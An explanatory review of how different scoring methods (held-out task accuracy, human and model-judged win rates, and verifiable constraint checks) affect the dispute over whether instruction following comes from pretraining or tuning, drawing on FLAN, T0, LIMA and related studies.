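# How the measure of instruction following shapes the dispute over pretraining and tuning

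## The dispute and the three ways of scoring it

Instruction following is a language model's ability to carry out a request made in ordinary words, such as to translate a sentence or summarise a letter. Developers train these models in stages, and researchers disagree about which stage the ability comes from. Some of the disagreement may arise because they have scored the ability in different ways.

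A language model assigns probabilities to text, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes the model's core operation as predicting the next token from the tokens before it. The model produces a whole response by repeating this operation.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions of the same sort, since many web pages contain such lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the pretraining objective "misaligned"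 because predicting a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks.

Instruction tuning is further supervised training on pairs of instructions and responses that someone has chosen as good. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but now the tokens come from those responses. In one form, called multitask tuning, researchers rewrite existing academic language datasets as instructions. For example, a dataset of labeled film reviews becomes thousands of requests to say whether a review is positive.

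Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually comes after that. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, describe three steps. Hired labellers write good answers to prompts, and the developers tune the base model, GPT-3, on about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then rank several outputs for the same prompt, and the developers train a separate reward model on these rankings to predict which output a labeller would prefer. Finally, the tuned model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the tuned model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Post-training means everything after pretraining, including instruction tuning and RLHF.

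### Two answers

One answer credits the tuning. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced FLAN, a Google model tuned on more than 60 datasets, with the idea that a model trained on tasks described by instructions "will learn to follow instructions and do so even for unseen tasks". Large base models could already do some new tasks zero-shot, that is, from a description alone with no worked examples in the prompt. An influential hypothesis held that they had learned this by accident, because ordinary text implicitly contains many tasks. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) used a model named T0 to test whether explicit training on many tasks could produce the same generalisation directly. Both groups reported gains on kinds of task that they had kept out of the tuning data.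 This description of tuning is still current, and *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) describes it as "explicitly teaching models to follow instructions".

The other answer, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, credits pretraining. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the hypothesis as the claim that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, meaning instruction tuning and RLHF, then teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can continue text in the style of a forum quarrel, an encyclopedia entry or an exam paper, and tuning settles it into the style of a helpful assistant.

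Zhou and colleagues infer that if the hypothesis is correct, and alignment is largely a matter of learning style, one could tune a pretrained model sufficiently "with a rather small set of examples". They tuned a model on 1,000 examples, and people comparing responses often liked its responses as much as those of far more heavily tuned products.

The hypothesis is supposed to imply the corollary. The experiment tests the corollary, and a positive result counts as support for the hypothesis. This is an ordinary way to argue in science, but a small set might suffice for some reason other than the hypothesis. Whether it suffices at all depends on the test that the tuned model has to pass, so the choice of test determines what "sufficiently" means.

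*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) pushes the original hypothesis further, claiming that post-training cannot bring out a capability that the model never acquired in pretraining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the milder view, that supervised tuning mostly elicits what is already there, as "a dominant perspective". Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* defends the idea that post-training extracts and amplifies behaviour latent in the base model, but rejects the word "superficial", because a base model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems then scores higher across a whole range of reasoning tests. So one can think that pretraining supplies the raw material and still think that tuning does a great deal.

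### How far apart the camps were

The FLAN and T0 papers do not argue against pretraining. Wei and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, tuned it for less than 2% as many steps as the pretraining had taken, and describe task-specific training as "complementary to general language modeling". Sanh and colleagues give pretraining more credit. They point out that many web pages list trivia questions with their answers, which amounts to supervised training data for question answering, and they hypothesise that such material in pretraining "plays a large role" in zero-shot generalisation. They take no position on why prompts help, though some researchers held that models come to understand prompts as instructions and others had challenged this.

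One sentence in the T0 paper's conclusion, however, calls multitask training "an effective alternative to unsupervised language model pretraining". T0 itself began as a pretrained model, so this probably means an alternative to more pretraining at a larger scale, but a reader looking for a rival camp could cite it as evidence of one.

On the other side, Zhou and colleagues tuned their model too, and nobody in the original exchange proposed to do without either pretraining or tuning. The picture of two opposed camps comes largely from later papers, above all *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023), which describes a consensus that had "ricocheted between the two extremes" within a year. Both extremes are ways of tuning. One is to tune on as much data as possible, and the paper's example is a successor to the FLAN collection with more than 15 million question-answer pairs. The other is to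 tune only on a small, high-quality set.

How much data to use is a practical question, separate from what the data does. A large collection might be useful merely because it covers many formats, and a small one might work because a general skill of obeying instructions is quick to learn. But there is a real disagreement about what the data does. To explain why tuning helped their large models and hurt their small ones, Wei and colleagues suggest that tuning uses up some of a model's capacity but also "teaches these models how to follow instructions". If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, there was little or no such skill left to teach, and the tuned model only had to learn what kind of document to write.

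### One prompt, two responses, three scores

An experiment needs a score to tell a skill from a format, and researchers have mostly used one of three. To see how they differ, suppose a user sends a model this request: "Is the following review positive or negative? Explain why, and use exactly two sentences." The review reads: "The kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The shop sent a new one the next morning, and I have bought from them twice since."

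Response A is: "Positive. The reviewer has bought from the shop twice since."

Response B is: "This review is positive. It opens with a complaint about a cracked lid, but the shop put that right by the next morning. The reviewer has gone back twice, which people seldom do after a bad experience."

Accuracy compares the label with an answer key. Both responses give the label "positive", which matches the key, so they tie. The explanation and the number of sentences do not affect the score. Studies of multitask tuning use a specific form of accuracy called held-out task accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on academic tasks of a kind absent from the tuning data, with no examples in the prompt.

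In preference scoring, a judge reads both responses and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its response wins. The judge may be a person or another language model, called a model judge. Most judges would probably choose B here, since it deals with the complaint and gives a fuller reason. A judge who counts sentences might choose A, and the method has no rule for deciding which judge is right.

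Constraint checking uses a short program, which here counts two sentences in A and three in B and passes only A. A requirement that a program can check this way is called a verifiable constraint. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test built from 25 types of verifiable constraint, including sentence counts. The paper appeared that November, after both sides had published their founding results.

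| Measure | What decides the score | Response A | Response B | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the label matches the key | Correct | Correct | Tie |
| Preference | Which response the judge picks | Loses | Wins | B |
| Constraint checking | Whether a program counts two sentences | Passes | Fails | A |

Small changes to the example show what each score misses. If A read "Positive. Kettles boil water," it would still get full marks for accuracy and for meeting the constraint, but the explanation would be worthless, and only a judge would mark it down. If B kept its graceful prose but called the review negative, A would now score higher on accuracy, while a judge who was in a hurry or liked long answers might still choose B.

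*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a space of inputs, a space of outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring function *S*(*x*, *y*) that gives a number to output *y* for input *x*. On this definition, replacing *S* changes the task even if the prompts and responses stay the same. Accuracy and constraint checking fit the definition directly, with *S* equal to 1 or 0. Preference fits less well because the judge needs a second response, *y′*, to compare with the first. Fixing the source of *y′* gives an ordinary score, but that score depends on the source chosen.

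### The claim under test

Jha and colleagues say that the lack of consensus about tuning is "due in part" to rapidly shifting ways of evaluating models. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* has a similar complaint about LIMA, namely that a few thousand examples can lift a narrow set of evaluations, several of them based on preference, without always improving harder capabilities. As an argument, the suspicion needs three premises:

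1. Each side's main evidence rests on one measure: held-out task accuracy for those who credit tuning, and win rate for those who credit pretraining.
2. The measures come apart on the same models, so that one model can beat another on accuracy and lose to it on win rate.
3. Switching the measure changes the conclusion about where the ability comes from.

If all three hold, the two sides disagree partly because they have been measuring different abilities.

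The premise about each side's evidence is roughly true of the FLAN, T0 and LIMA papers, but no measure is exclusive to one side. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on human preference, and found that labellers preferred the outputs of a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This win-rate result appears to favour tuning, but a defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis can accept it and say that the small model had learned the format that labellers like. RLHF trains a model towards responses that labellers prefer, and win rate then measures how often they prefer them.

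The three scores might well rise and fall together over several hundred prompts, even though they differed on the invented pair of responses about a kettle, since a stronger model tends to be better at most things. Jha and colleagues did find that the scores diverged when they scored the same tuned models both ways. More recent results are less consistent. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on a selected tenth of a dataset and compared it with the same model tuned on all of it. With the WizardLM dataset, the model judge favoured the version tuned on less data. That version also scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (64.9 against 61.3), but lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (52.8 against 55.4). The judge's preference matched one academic test and not the other, so "accuracy"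 may be too broad a category.

Some mismatches between scores are not evidence for this premise, either. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a base model's results on multiple-choice knowledge tests correlate only weakly with how well its tuned version handles open-ended instructions. The comparison changes both the measure and the stage of training, so either change could explain the weak correlation.

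The premise that a new measure changes the conclusion needs the most support. Suppose two tuned models do swap places when the score changes. A believer in the superficial alignment hypothesis can reply that tuning taught one model the format of exams and the other the format of conversation, and that pretraining supplied the ability in both cases. The conclusion would then stay the same despite the new ranking. The argument needs a case in which a fair reader would credit tuning under one score and pretraining under another, for the same models.

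Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a rival explanation, attributing much of the dispute to undefined terms. The hypothesis lacks definitions of "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats", so its supporters make seemingly unrelated arguments, while its critics read it as predicting that performance should level off after very little tuning. Two researchers who agreed on every score could still disagree about what counts as a capability, and a shared measure would not resolve that disagreement.

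## Accuracy on academic tasks kept out of training

The claim that FLAN follows instructions "even for unseen tasks" depends on what counts as unseen, and Wei and colleagues chose a strict rule. They sorted 62 public text datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise shows the hypothesis to be true. A dataset counts as unseen only if the tuning data contained nothing from its cluster, so testing on an unseen NLI dataset means leaving every NLI dataset out of tuning.

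The experiment runs as follows:

1. The researchers write ten templates for each dataset, which turn a raw example into an instruction. Up to three of the ten reverse the task, for instance by asking for a film review with a given sentiment.
2. They choose one cluster to hold out, and also remove any cluster that closely resembles it. When they held out NLI, they removed paraphrase detection too.
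3. They tune the base model on the remaining clusters, putting each training example into a randomly chosen template.
4. They give the tuned model questions from the held-out cluster, with an instruction and no worked examples, and average its score over the templates.
5. They go back to the base model and repeat the procedure with another cluster held out.

FLAN is therefore a family of models, one for each held-out cluster, all made from a base model called LaMDA-PT with 137 billion parameters.

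The rule covers only the tuning data. LaMDA-PT had already been pretrained on about 2.5 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, and some of that text probably resembled the held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues searched it for the test examples and found that many overlapped with it. In some datasets, almost all of the overlap came from background passages. They found no evidence that the overlap had raised the scores much. Sorting datasets into tasks also takes judgement. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the T0 paper, calls the categories "fuzzy" and groups datasets by format rather than by skill, since a skill such as common sense can cover anything from school science to household repairs.

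### Scoring one answer

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) quotes the first item of RTE, an NLI dataset written by experts. The premise is "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet," and the hypothesis is "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq." If a template adds the question "Does the first text show that the second is true?", the correct answer is "no".

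FLAN and T0 score such items by rank classification. The researchers fix the allowed answers, here "yes" and "no", and compute how probable the model finds each one as a continuation of the prompt. For a prompt *x* and an option *o* made of tokens *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, the log-likelihood is

log *p*(*o* | *x*) = Σᵢ log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *o*₁, …, *o*ᵢ₋₁).

The option with the highest value counts as the model's answer, even if the model would never have written it. Each extra token adds zero or a negative number to an option's value, so long options tend to have lower values than short ones. Sanh and colleagues did not correct for this.

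The alternative is to let the model write and compare its text with a reference. Exact match is the usual test for labels and short answers. For longer text, BLEU and ROUGE-L measure overlap. BLEU counts short runs of words that a translation shares with a reference translation, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts.

The invented probabilities below show how the two methods treat the item about Iraq.

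| Continuation | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| "no" | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| "not necessarily" | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Another question of the same sort | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The tuned model gets the item right under both free generation and rank classification. If the base model writes freely, it will probably produce another question or something else that doesn't match the key. It is also wrong under rank classification, because it gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.01. But it gives the two negative answers a combined probability of 0.05, so it leans towards the right answer and loses the point because it would have worded that answer differently.

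Wei and colleagues knew of this defect. To address it, they ended each classification prompt with a list of the allowed answers. Such lists had been used throughout the tuned model's training, while the base model got prompts written for GPT-3 instead. Researchers still have to choose a scoring method when they test newer models. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) reports perfect accuracy for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, on a comprehension test when the score compares the log probabilities of right and wrong responses.

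### What the tuned models gained

Without worked examples, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, using the template that had done best on a development set for each dataset. Comparing FLAN with its own base model gives better evidence about the effect of tuning, because the pretraining is the same. The table gives some of Wei and colleagues' results. FLAN's scores are averages over templates, and the middle column shows the base model's scores with a few solved examples in its prompt.

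| Dataset and task | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment (guessing gives 50) | 51.0 | 92.3 (5 examples) | 92.6 |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 18.4 | 55.1 (10 examples) | 55.0 |
| WMT '14, French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 (5 examples) | 35.5 |
| StoryCloze, choosing a story's ending (guessing gives 50) | 79.5 | 83.7 (10 examples) | 92.2 |
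| ANLI R1, difficult NLI (guessing gives 33.3) | 39.6 | 39.0 (5 examples) | 47.7 |

Tuning did not improve accuracy on every task. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to). On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending to a passage, FLAN scored 56.4 and the base model 57.0. Many of these tests involve finishing a sentence, which the model already learned to do in pretraining, so Wei and colleagues consider instructions largely redundant for them.

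"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether variety in the tuning data matters by holding out natural language inference, trivia-style questions and common sense together, then adding the other task clusters to the tuning data one at a time. The average held-out score rose with each addition except sentiment analysis and was still rising at seven clusters. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised performance by almost 10%, but the number of templates per dataset made very little difference. That is odd if the model is learning to read instructions, since one would expect practice with different wordings to help.

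The gains also depended on model size. The two largest of five models, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, improved on held-out tasks, while the three with 8 billion or fewer got worse.

T0 did not fit this pattern. It has 11 billion parameters, and Sanh and colleagues found gains even in a version with 3 billion. They suggest that a different kind of pretraining, or more varied and inventive prompts, may explain the difference. They collected their prompts through an open call that drew 36 contributors, and in their experiments more prompts per dataset raised scores on held-out tasks. They held out four kinds of task at once: NLI, coreference, sentence completion and deciding which sense of a word a text uses. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, though it is about sixteen times smaller.

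One of the two exceptions was HellaSwag, where T0's median accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when the researchers removed the instructions from the prompts. Although T0 was tuned to follow instructions, including them lowered its accuracy by 24 points on this test, where the text alone already made the task clear.

Later projects added more tasks. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) contains over 1,600, each with a written definition. The English part has about 757 training tasks and 119 test tasks. The usual prompt includes two solved examples as well as the definition, so this is no longer a test of instructions alone. The project's tuned model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0 in ROUGE-L, compared with 32.3 for T0 at the same size, according to Kung and Peng (2023) in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*.

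*The Flan Collection* (2023) merged the earlier public collections and added new templates and a mixture of prompt formats. The merged data produced better results than each of the older collections, often by large margins. The held-out tests were MMLU and BBH, a set of hard tasks from a community benchmark called BIG-bench, while NLI and question answering had moved into the tuning data. Because MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, "held out" has a weaker meaning here than it did for FLAN. It means only that the tuning data did not include that particular benchmark. Researchers still use tests like these to judge instruction data, as Han and Huang did in 2026.

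### Knowing the answer and giving an allowed one

The middle column of the FLAN table casts doubt on whether the gains came from new knowledge or skill. On sentiment, trivia and French translation, the base model scored poorly without examples but matched FLAN after five or ten. Ten solved trivia questions can hardly teach a model the answers to thousands of others. The base model must already have known many of the answers, and it learned from the examples to give only a short answer. Tuning may have taught FLAN the same thing in advance.

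On ANLI, by contrast, five examples did not improve the base model's accuracy, which stayed a few points above guessing, and FLAN scored eight points higher. StoryCloze falls between trivia and ANLI. Five examples may have been too few to convey a harder task, but on this evidence the superficial alignment hypothesis explains the trivia result much more easily than the ANLI one.

Kung and Peng directly measured how much giving allowed answers contributes to accuracy. They used *Super-NaturalInstructions* and a 770-million-parameter T5 model whose answers were not restricted to the allowed labels. On classification tasks, tuning on one example per training task raised the share of outputs that were allowed labels from 27% to 97%, and exact-match accuracy from 12.78% to 43%. A baseline that picked at random from each task's allowed labels scored 42.6%.

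A little arithmetic makes the source of the gain clearer. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are allowed labels, multiplied by the share of those labels that are right:

accuracy = *v* × *c*.

The share of allowed labels that were correct, *c*, is 12.78 / 27, or about 47%, for the untuned model and 43 / 97, or about 44%, for the lightly tuned one. On these averages, the whole improvement came from *v*, the share of answers that were allowed labels, and the model was no better at choosing between labels than before. The calculation is rough, because the untuned model may have produced allowed labels mostly on the easier tasks. Tuning on 200 examples per training task raised accuracy to 52%, so *c* rose to at least 52%, well above guessing.

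The same effect can reverse a comparison between two models. T0's accuracy on these classification tasks was 34.03%, worse than random guessing, while the small Tk-Instruct's was 44.29%. But only about 65% of T0's outputs were allowed labels. When Kung and Peng restricted both models to the allowed labels during generation, T0's accuracy on the same questions rose to 51.31%, ahead of Tk-Instruct's 47.12%. Someone who saw only the usual overall ROUGE-L scores, 32.28 for T0 and 45.34 for Tk-Instruct, would have concluded that Tk-Instruct's tuning was far better.

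This is why people who judge a model only by its free-text score tend to credit tuning. That score more than triples, so they infer that tuning taught the model to do new tasks. But *c* is about the same before and after tuning, which suggests that the model could already choose answers about as well and that tuning taught it what an answer should look like. This is close to what Zhou and colleagues mean by learning a format.

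A defender of tuning could reply that if a prompt lists the allowed labels and the model writes something else, it has failed to follow the instruction. The jump from 27% to 97% would then be a gain in the ability under dispute, and discounting it as "only format" would assume the conclusion. The reply seems right about what counts as an instruction. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that tuning teaches a model how to perform tasks it was never trained on, which is what made the FLAN and T0 results striking.

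### Tuning without the instructions

Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN's performance depends on the instructions used in tuning. They tuned one version on inputs and outputs without instructions, and another with only the task and dataset names before each input. Averaged over four held-out task clusters, FLAN scored 55.2, the version with names scored 47.0 at best, and the version with neither scored 37.3. They conclude that instructions in tuning are crucial. However, the version tuned without either was first given instructions in the test, so part of its lower score may come from the change of format.

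Kung and Peng used the same altered definitions in tuning and in testing. For classification tasks, they cut each definition down to a list of labels. A paragraph about finding the sentence that makes a story incoherent became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that call for written text, they deleted the definition altogether. Models tuned this way did almost as well as those tuned on the full definitions, whether they saw 10 examples per task or 800. The result held for other models. T0 with 3 billion parameters scored 60.69 with stripped prompts and 61.93 with the originals. LLaMA 7B, a base model from 2023, scored 56.61% on classification with stripped prompts and 59.19% with the originals, compared with 4.40% before tuning.

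Models tuned on misleading examples, which had the right format but the wrong answer, did almost as well as models tuned on correct examples when there were up to 50 training examples per task. With 200, the models tuned on correct examples did slightly better.

The apparent benefit of full definitions was sometimes spurious. In one task, the model had to say what a number in a text refers to, and the correct answer usually began with the word "REFERENCE", which appears eight times in the full definition. The model tuned on full definitions wrote that word in 55% of its answers, compared with 4% for the model tuned on stripped ones. It scored 33.8 ROUGE-L points higher on the task, though neither model got a single such answer exactly right.

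Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, ran a similar study on the same collection, retraining models after deleting one kind of content from every definition. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 53.63 on their validation tasks with full definitions and 44.26 with none. Deleting everything about the labels lowered the score to 43.85, so definitions without label information were no better than no definitions. Deleting every description of the input lowered the score by only two points. A bare form giving the category, reasoning type, domain and label list scored 53.21, about as well as the full text.

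The two studies differ, though, on label definitions. A label list gives the words the model may use, whereas a label definition explains what they mean in the task. Yin and colleagues found that removing the definitions lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's classification score by almost 10 points, but a model of the size Kung and Peng mainly used lost less than 3. A model that uses the definitions is relying on more than format. Larger models may therefore get more out of their instructions, but size can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 7B also lost less than 3 points when Kung and Peng gave it only the labels.

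A more basic problem with retraining experiments is that they show a model can reach a given score without the definition, not that a model tuned with the definition ignores it. A model tuned without definitions can learn to infer the task from the one or two solved examples in the prompts. Tests on models already tuned are more direct evidence, but their results are mixed. Yin and colleagues deleted phrases from definitions whenever the deletion did not lower the score. They removed about 60% of the tokens, and the 3-billion-parameter model's performance rose by roughly 3 points, though choosing deletions by their effect on the score may inflate this figure. But Kung and Peng tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on varied instructions and responses that an OpenAI model had generated. When they removed the definitions, its score on written answers fell from 44.40 to 34.80, so Alpaca was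 evidently using them.

Kung and Peng also acknowledge that they tested no model trained with RLHF and none larger than 7 billion parameters. They add that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree, a possibility they did not study. This is a large gap for the dispute about pretraining, because their results could mean either that neither stage taught the models to follow instructions or that pretraining had already taught them as much as the test required.

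### Irrelevant prompts, and what people do with them

Webson and Pavlick kept the task, natural language inference (NLI), fixed and varied the prompt, using more than 30 templates in several categories. Instructive templates describe the task. Misleading ones ask for a different task, such as judging whether the premise is grammatical. Irrelevant ones put an unrelated sentence between the two texts, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock. The last category adds no words to the texts. If models read prompts as people are supposed to, they should perform much better with the instructive templates.

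In most of the experiments, the models first learned from 4 to 256 examples written in the template being tested. Models ranging from 235 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. The words used as labels mattered far more. With 32 examples and a good template, the small model ALBERT had a median accuracy 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant yes than when the researchers swapped "yes" and "no".

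Only T0 and its relatives did much better than chance on RTE without examples, so they are the relevant case for held-out accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter T0 performed practically the same with instructive and misleading templates. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version tuned on more datasets, distinguished all the template categories on average, so broader tuning may have made the model more sensitive to what a prompt means. Individual prompts still gave strange results. For example, T0++ scored 78% when asked whether the text was grammatical, the same score as with a proper NLI instruction. A model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7%, since all the sentences are grammatical.

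Webson and Pavlick rejected the possibility that the models were just ignoring their prompts. Templates with no added words did far worse than irrelevant ones, so the extra words had some effect. They also granted that the models might be solving NLI by shortcuts, in which case a good instruction would have made little difference.

The original argument about irrelevant prompts assumed that people would do badly with them. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested this on paid online workers in the United States, each of whom saw one test item before some control questions. People did well with irrelevant prompts. When the prompt contained a complaint about Middle English inflections, they gave the correct NLI answer 79% of the time, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. Apparently both people and models guess the intended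 task from seeing two sentences followed by a yes-or-no choice. This makes the original result on irrelevant prompts much weaker as a criticism of models.

The results were different for misleading prompts, which asked for a task other than NLI. The researchers had picked sentence pairs for which the two tasks have opposite answers, so every response showed which task the respondent was doing. People did what the prompt asked, so their NLI accuracy fell. T0++ and Flan-T5, a model tuned on many academic tasks including NLI, tended to do NLI anyway, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, but unevenly. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it gave the NLI answer on all five items, while people consistently answered the question they were asked.

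In this design, a high NLI score suggests that the model is not following the instruction. Ordinary held-out accuracy cannot reveal this, because the instructed task is also the obvious guess, so a model that ignores the instruction can still get a perfect score. Webson and colleagues suggest that more pretraining, better tuning data and RLHF may together have brought GPT-4's behavior closer to that of people, but OpenAI had disclosed too little for them to say which mattered.

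## Win rates judged by people or by models

Held-out accuracy requires an answer key, and many ordinary requests have none. In one test prompt from the LIMA study, a parent asks how to help a clever six-year-old make friends when she finds the children at school boring. Two good replies might not share a single sentence. Preference scoring can still evaluate such replies because it relies on a judge instead of a key.

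The judge can often call a tie, so researchers have to decide what a tie is worth. If a model wins on *w* of *N* prompts and ties on *t*, then

win rate = 100 × (*w* + λ*t*) / *N*,

where λ is 1 if a tie counts as a win, ½ if it counts as half a win, and 0 if it counts as a loss.

Zhou and colleagues report in their abstract that LIMA's responses were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. This figure counts ties as wins (λ = 1). People chose LIMA's response on 18% of the prompts and GPT-4's on 57%, and called the other 25% ties. LIMA's win rate falls to 30.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and to 18% if ties count as losses.

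The table shows the same calculation for all five models compared with LIMA. Zhou and colleagues made Alpaca 65B by tuning LIMA's base model on 52,000 examples. The other four were commercial models as they stood in April 2023: DaVinci003 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Bard from Google, and Claude from Anthropic.

| Rival | LIMA wins | Tie | LIMA loses | Ties as wins | Ties as halves | Ties as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
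| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 74 | 63.5 | 53 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 65 | 54.5 | 44 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 58 | 45.5 | 33 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 46 | 35 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 43 | 30.5 | 18 |

Against Bard and DaVinci003, whether LIMA's win rate is above or below 50% depends on how ties are counted. If ties count as wins, both models in a comparison can score above 50%. Counted this way, GPT-4 equalled or beat LIMA on 82% of prompts and LIMA equalled or beat GPT-4 on 43%, for a total of 125%. If each tie counts as half a win, the two models' win rates always add up to 100%, so this convention is safer for comparisons.

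Ties in this study included slight preferences, because the option read "Neither is significantly better". *MetaAI*, a critical post about LIMA on the forum LessWrong, tried to estimate those preferences. The critic assumed that strength of preference follows a normal curve, with ties in a band around zero. LIMA won 18% of comparisons, which puts one edge of the band at −0.92 standard deviations, and won or tied 43%, which puts the other edge at −0.18. The midpoint is −0.55, which implies that people forced to choose would have picked LIMA over GPT-4 about 29% of the time.

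### The LIMA experiment

LIMA is a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, tuned on 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took 400 of these from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, and wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers that were 1,200 to 4,096 characters long and not in the first person. They wrote their own answers in a consistent tone, usually acknowledging the question before answering it. As a result, the requests varied, but the responses were mostly long and similar in style.

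Of the 300 test prompts, 70 were questions from Reddit and 230 were written by a second group of the researchers. The two groups had talked a good deal beforehand, and the paper acknowledges this gave them some shared assumptions. In a sample of 50 test prompts, 43 had a training example in a related format. Under the rule used for FLAN, most of those 43 prompts would probably not count as unseen.

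Each model wrote one response per prompt. Paid crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's, and Zhou and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the same pairs and instructions. Counting each tie as half a win, GPT-4 gave LIMA win rates of 73.5% against Alpaca, 65.5% against DaVinci003, 40% against Bard, 25.5% against Claude and 26.5% against GPT-4 itself. The ranking of the other models is nearly the same as with human judges, but the margins are mostly wider. GPT-4 scored LIMA four points lower than people did against GPT-4, and nine and a half points lower against Claude, so these figures are not clear evidence that it favoured its own writing.

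The researchers measured agreement by having several judges annotate the same 50 pairs. For any two judges, each pair earned a point if they gave the same verdict, half a point if only one of them called a tie, and nothing otherwise. Agreement was between 78% and 82% among the human judges, and 78% or 79% between GPT-4 and people. This scoring is generous, because a pair earns at least half a point whenever either judge calls a tie. Two judges answering at random, with the study's overall frequencies of wins, ties and losses, would score about 53%. The real figures are well above that, but people still disagreed fairly often about which response was better.

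Sampling error also adds uncertainty of about five points either way on 300 prompts, so LIMA's 54.5% against DaVinci003 is barely distinguishable from a draw. This uncertainty matters because DaVinci003 had gone through RLHF, and Zhou and colleagues call LIMA's lead over it striking.

Most of the comparisons also mix the effects of pretraining and tuning. GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 each had their own pretraining, so LIMA might have beaten DaVinci003 because LLaMA was a better base model, or lost to GPT-4 because LLaMA was a worse one. Neither result would then be much evidence about tuning. Only Alpaca 65B shares LIMA's base model, and LIMA beat it easily with a fifty-second of the tuning data. But the two tuning sets also differ in quality and length, and Alpaca's machine-written responses had gone through little screening. The result shows that a small, carefully made set can beat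 a large, poorly screened one, but it leaves open whether a large, carefully made set would do better still.

Preferences are relative, so the researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They rated 25 excellent, passed 19 and failed 6 for not meeting the requirements of the prompt. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the tuning data, they rated 9 responses excellent, passed 7 and failed 4. They acknowledge that this is a small sample, but the results suggest that LIMA could handle unfamiliar requests about as well as familiar ones.

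### Sixteen times more data

Zhou and colleagues tested whether more tuning examples improved a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. They tuned it on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples, then repeatedly doubled the number up to 32,000. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) graded the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The average grade did not rise as the number of examples grew.

Other changes to the data did affect the grade. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers produced an average of 3.83, compared with 3.33 for 2,000 unfiltered answers and 3.49 for 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. The researchers conclude that quality and variety matter and that quantity alone may not.

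This conclusion depends on what the grader was told to reward. A response earned a 3 if it was clear and complete but might lack detail. A 4 required detail and additional information or explanation. A 5 went to an insightful response that was poorly organised, and a 6 to one made easy to read "by explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". An insightful, well-organised answer in plain paragraphs fits neither of the top two grades. None of the six grade descriptions mentions whether the answer is true.

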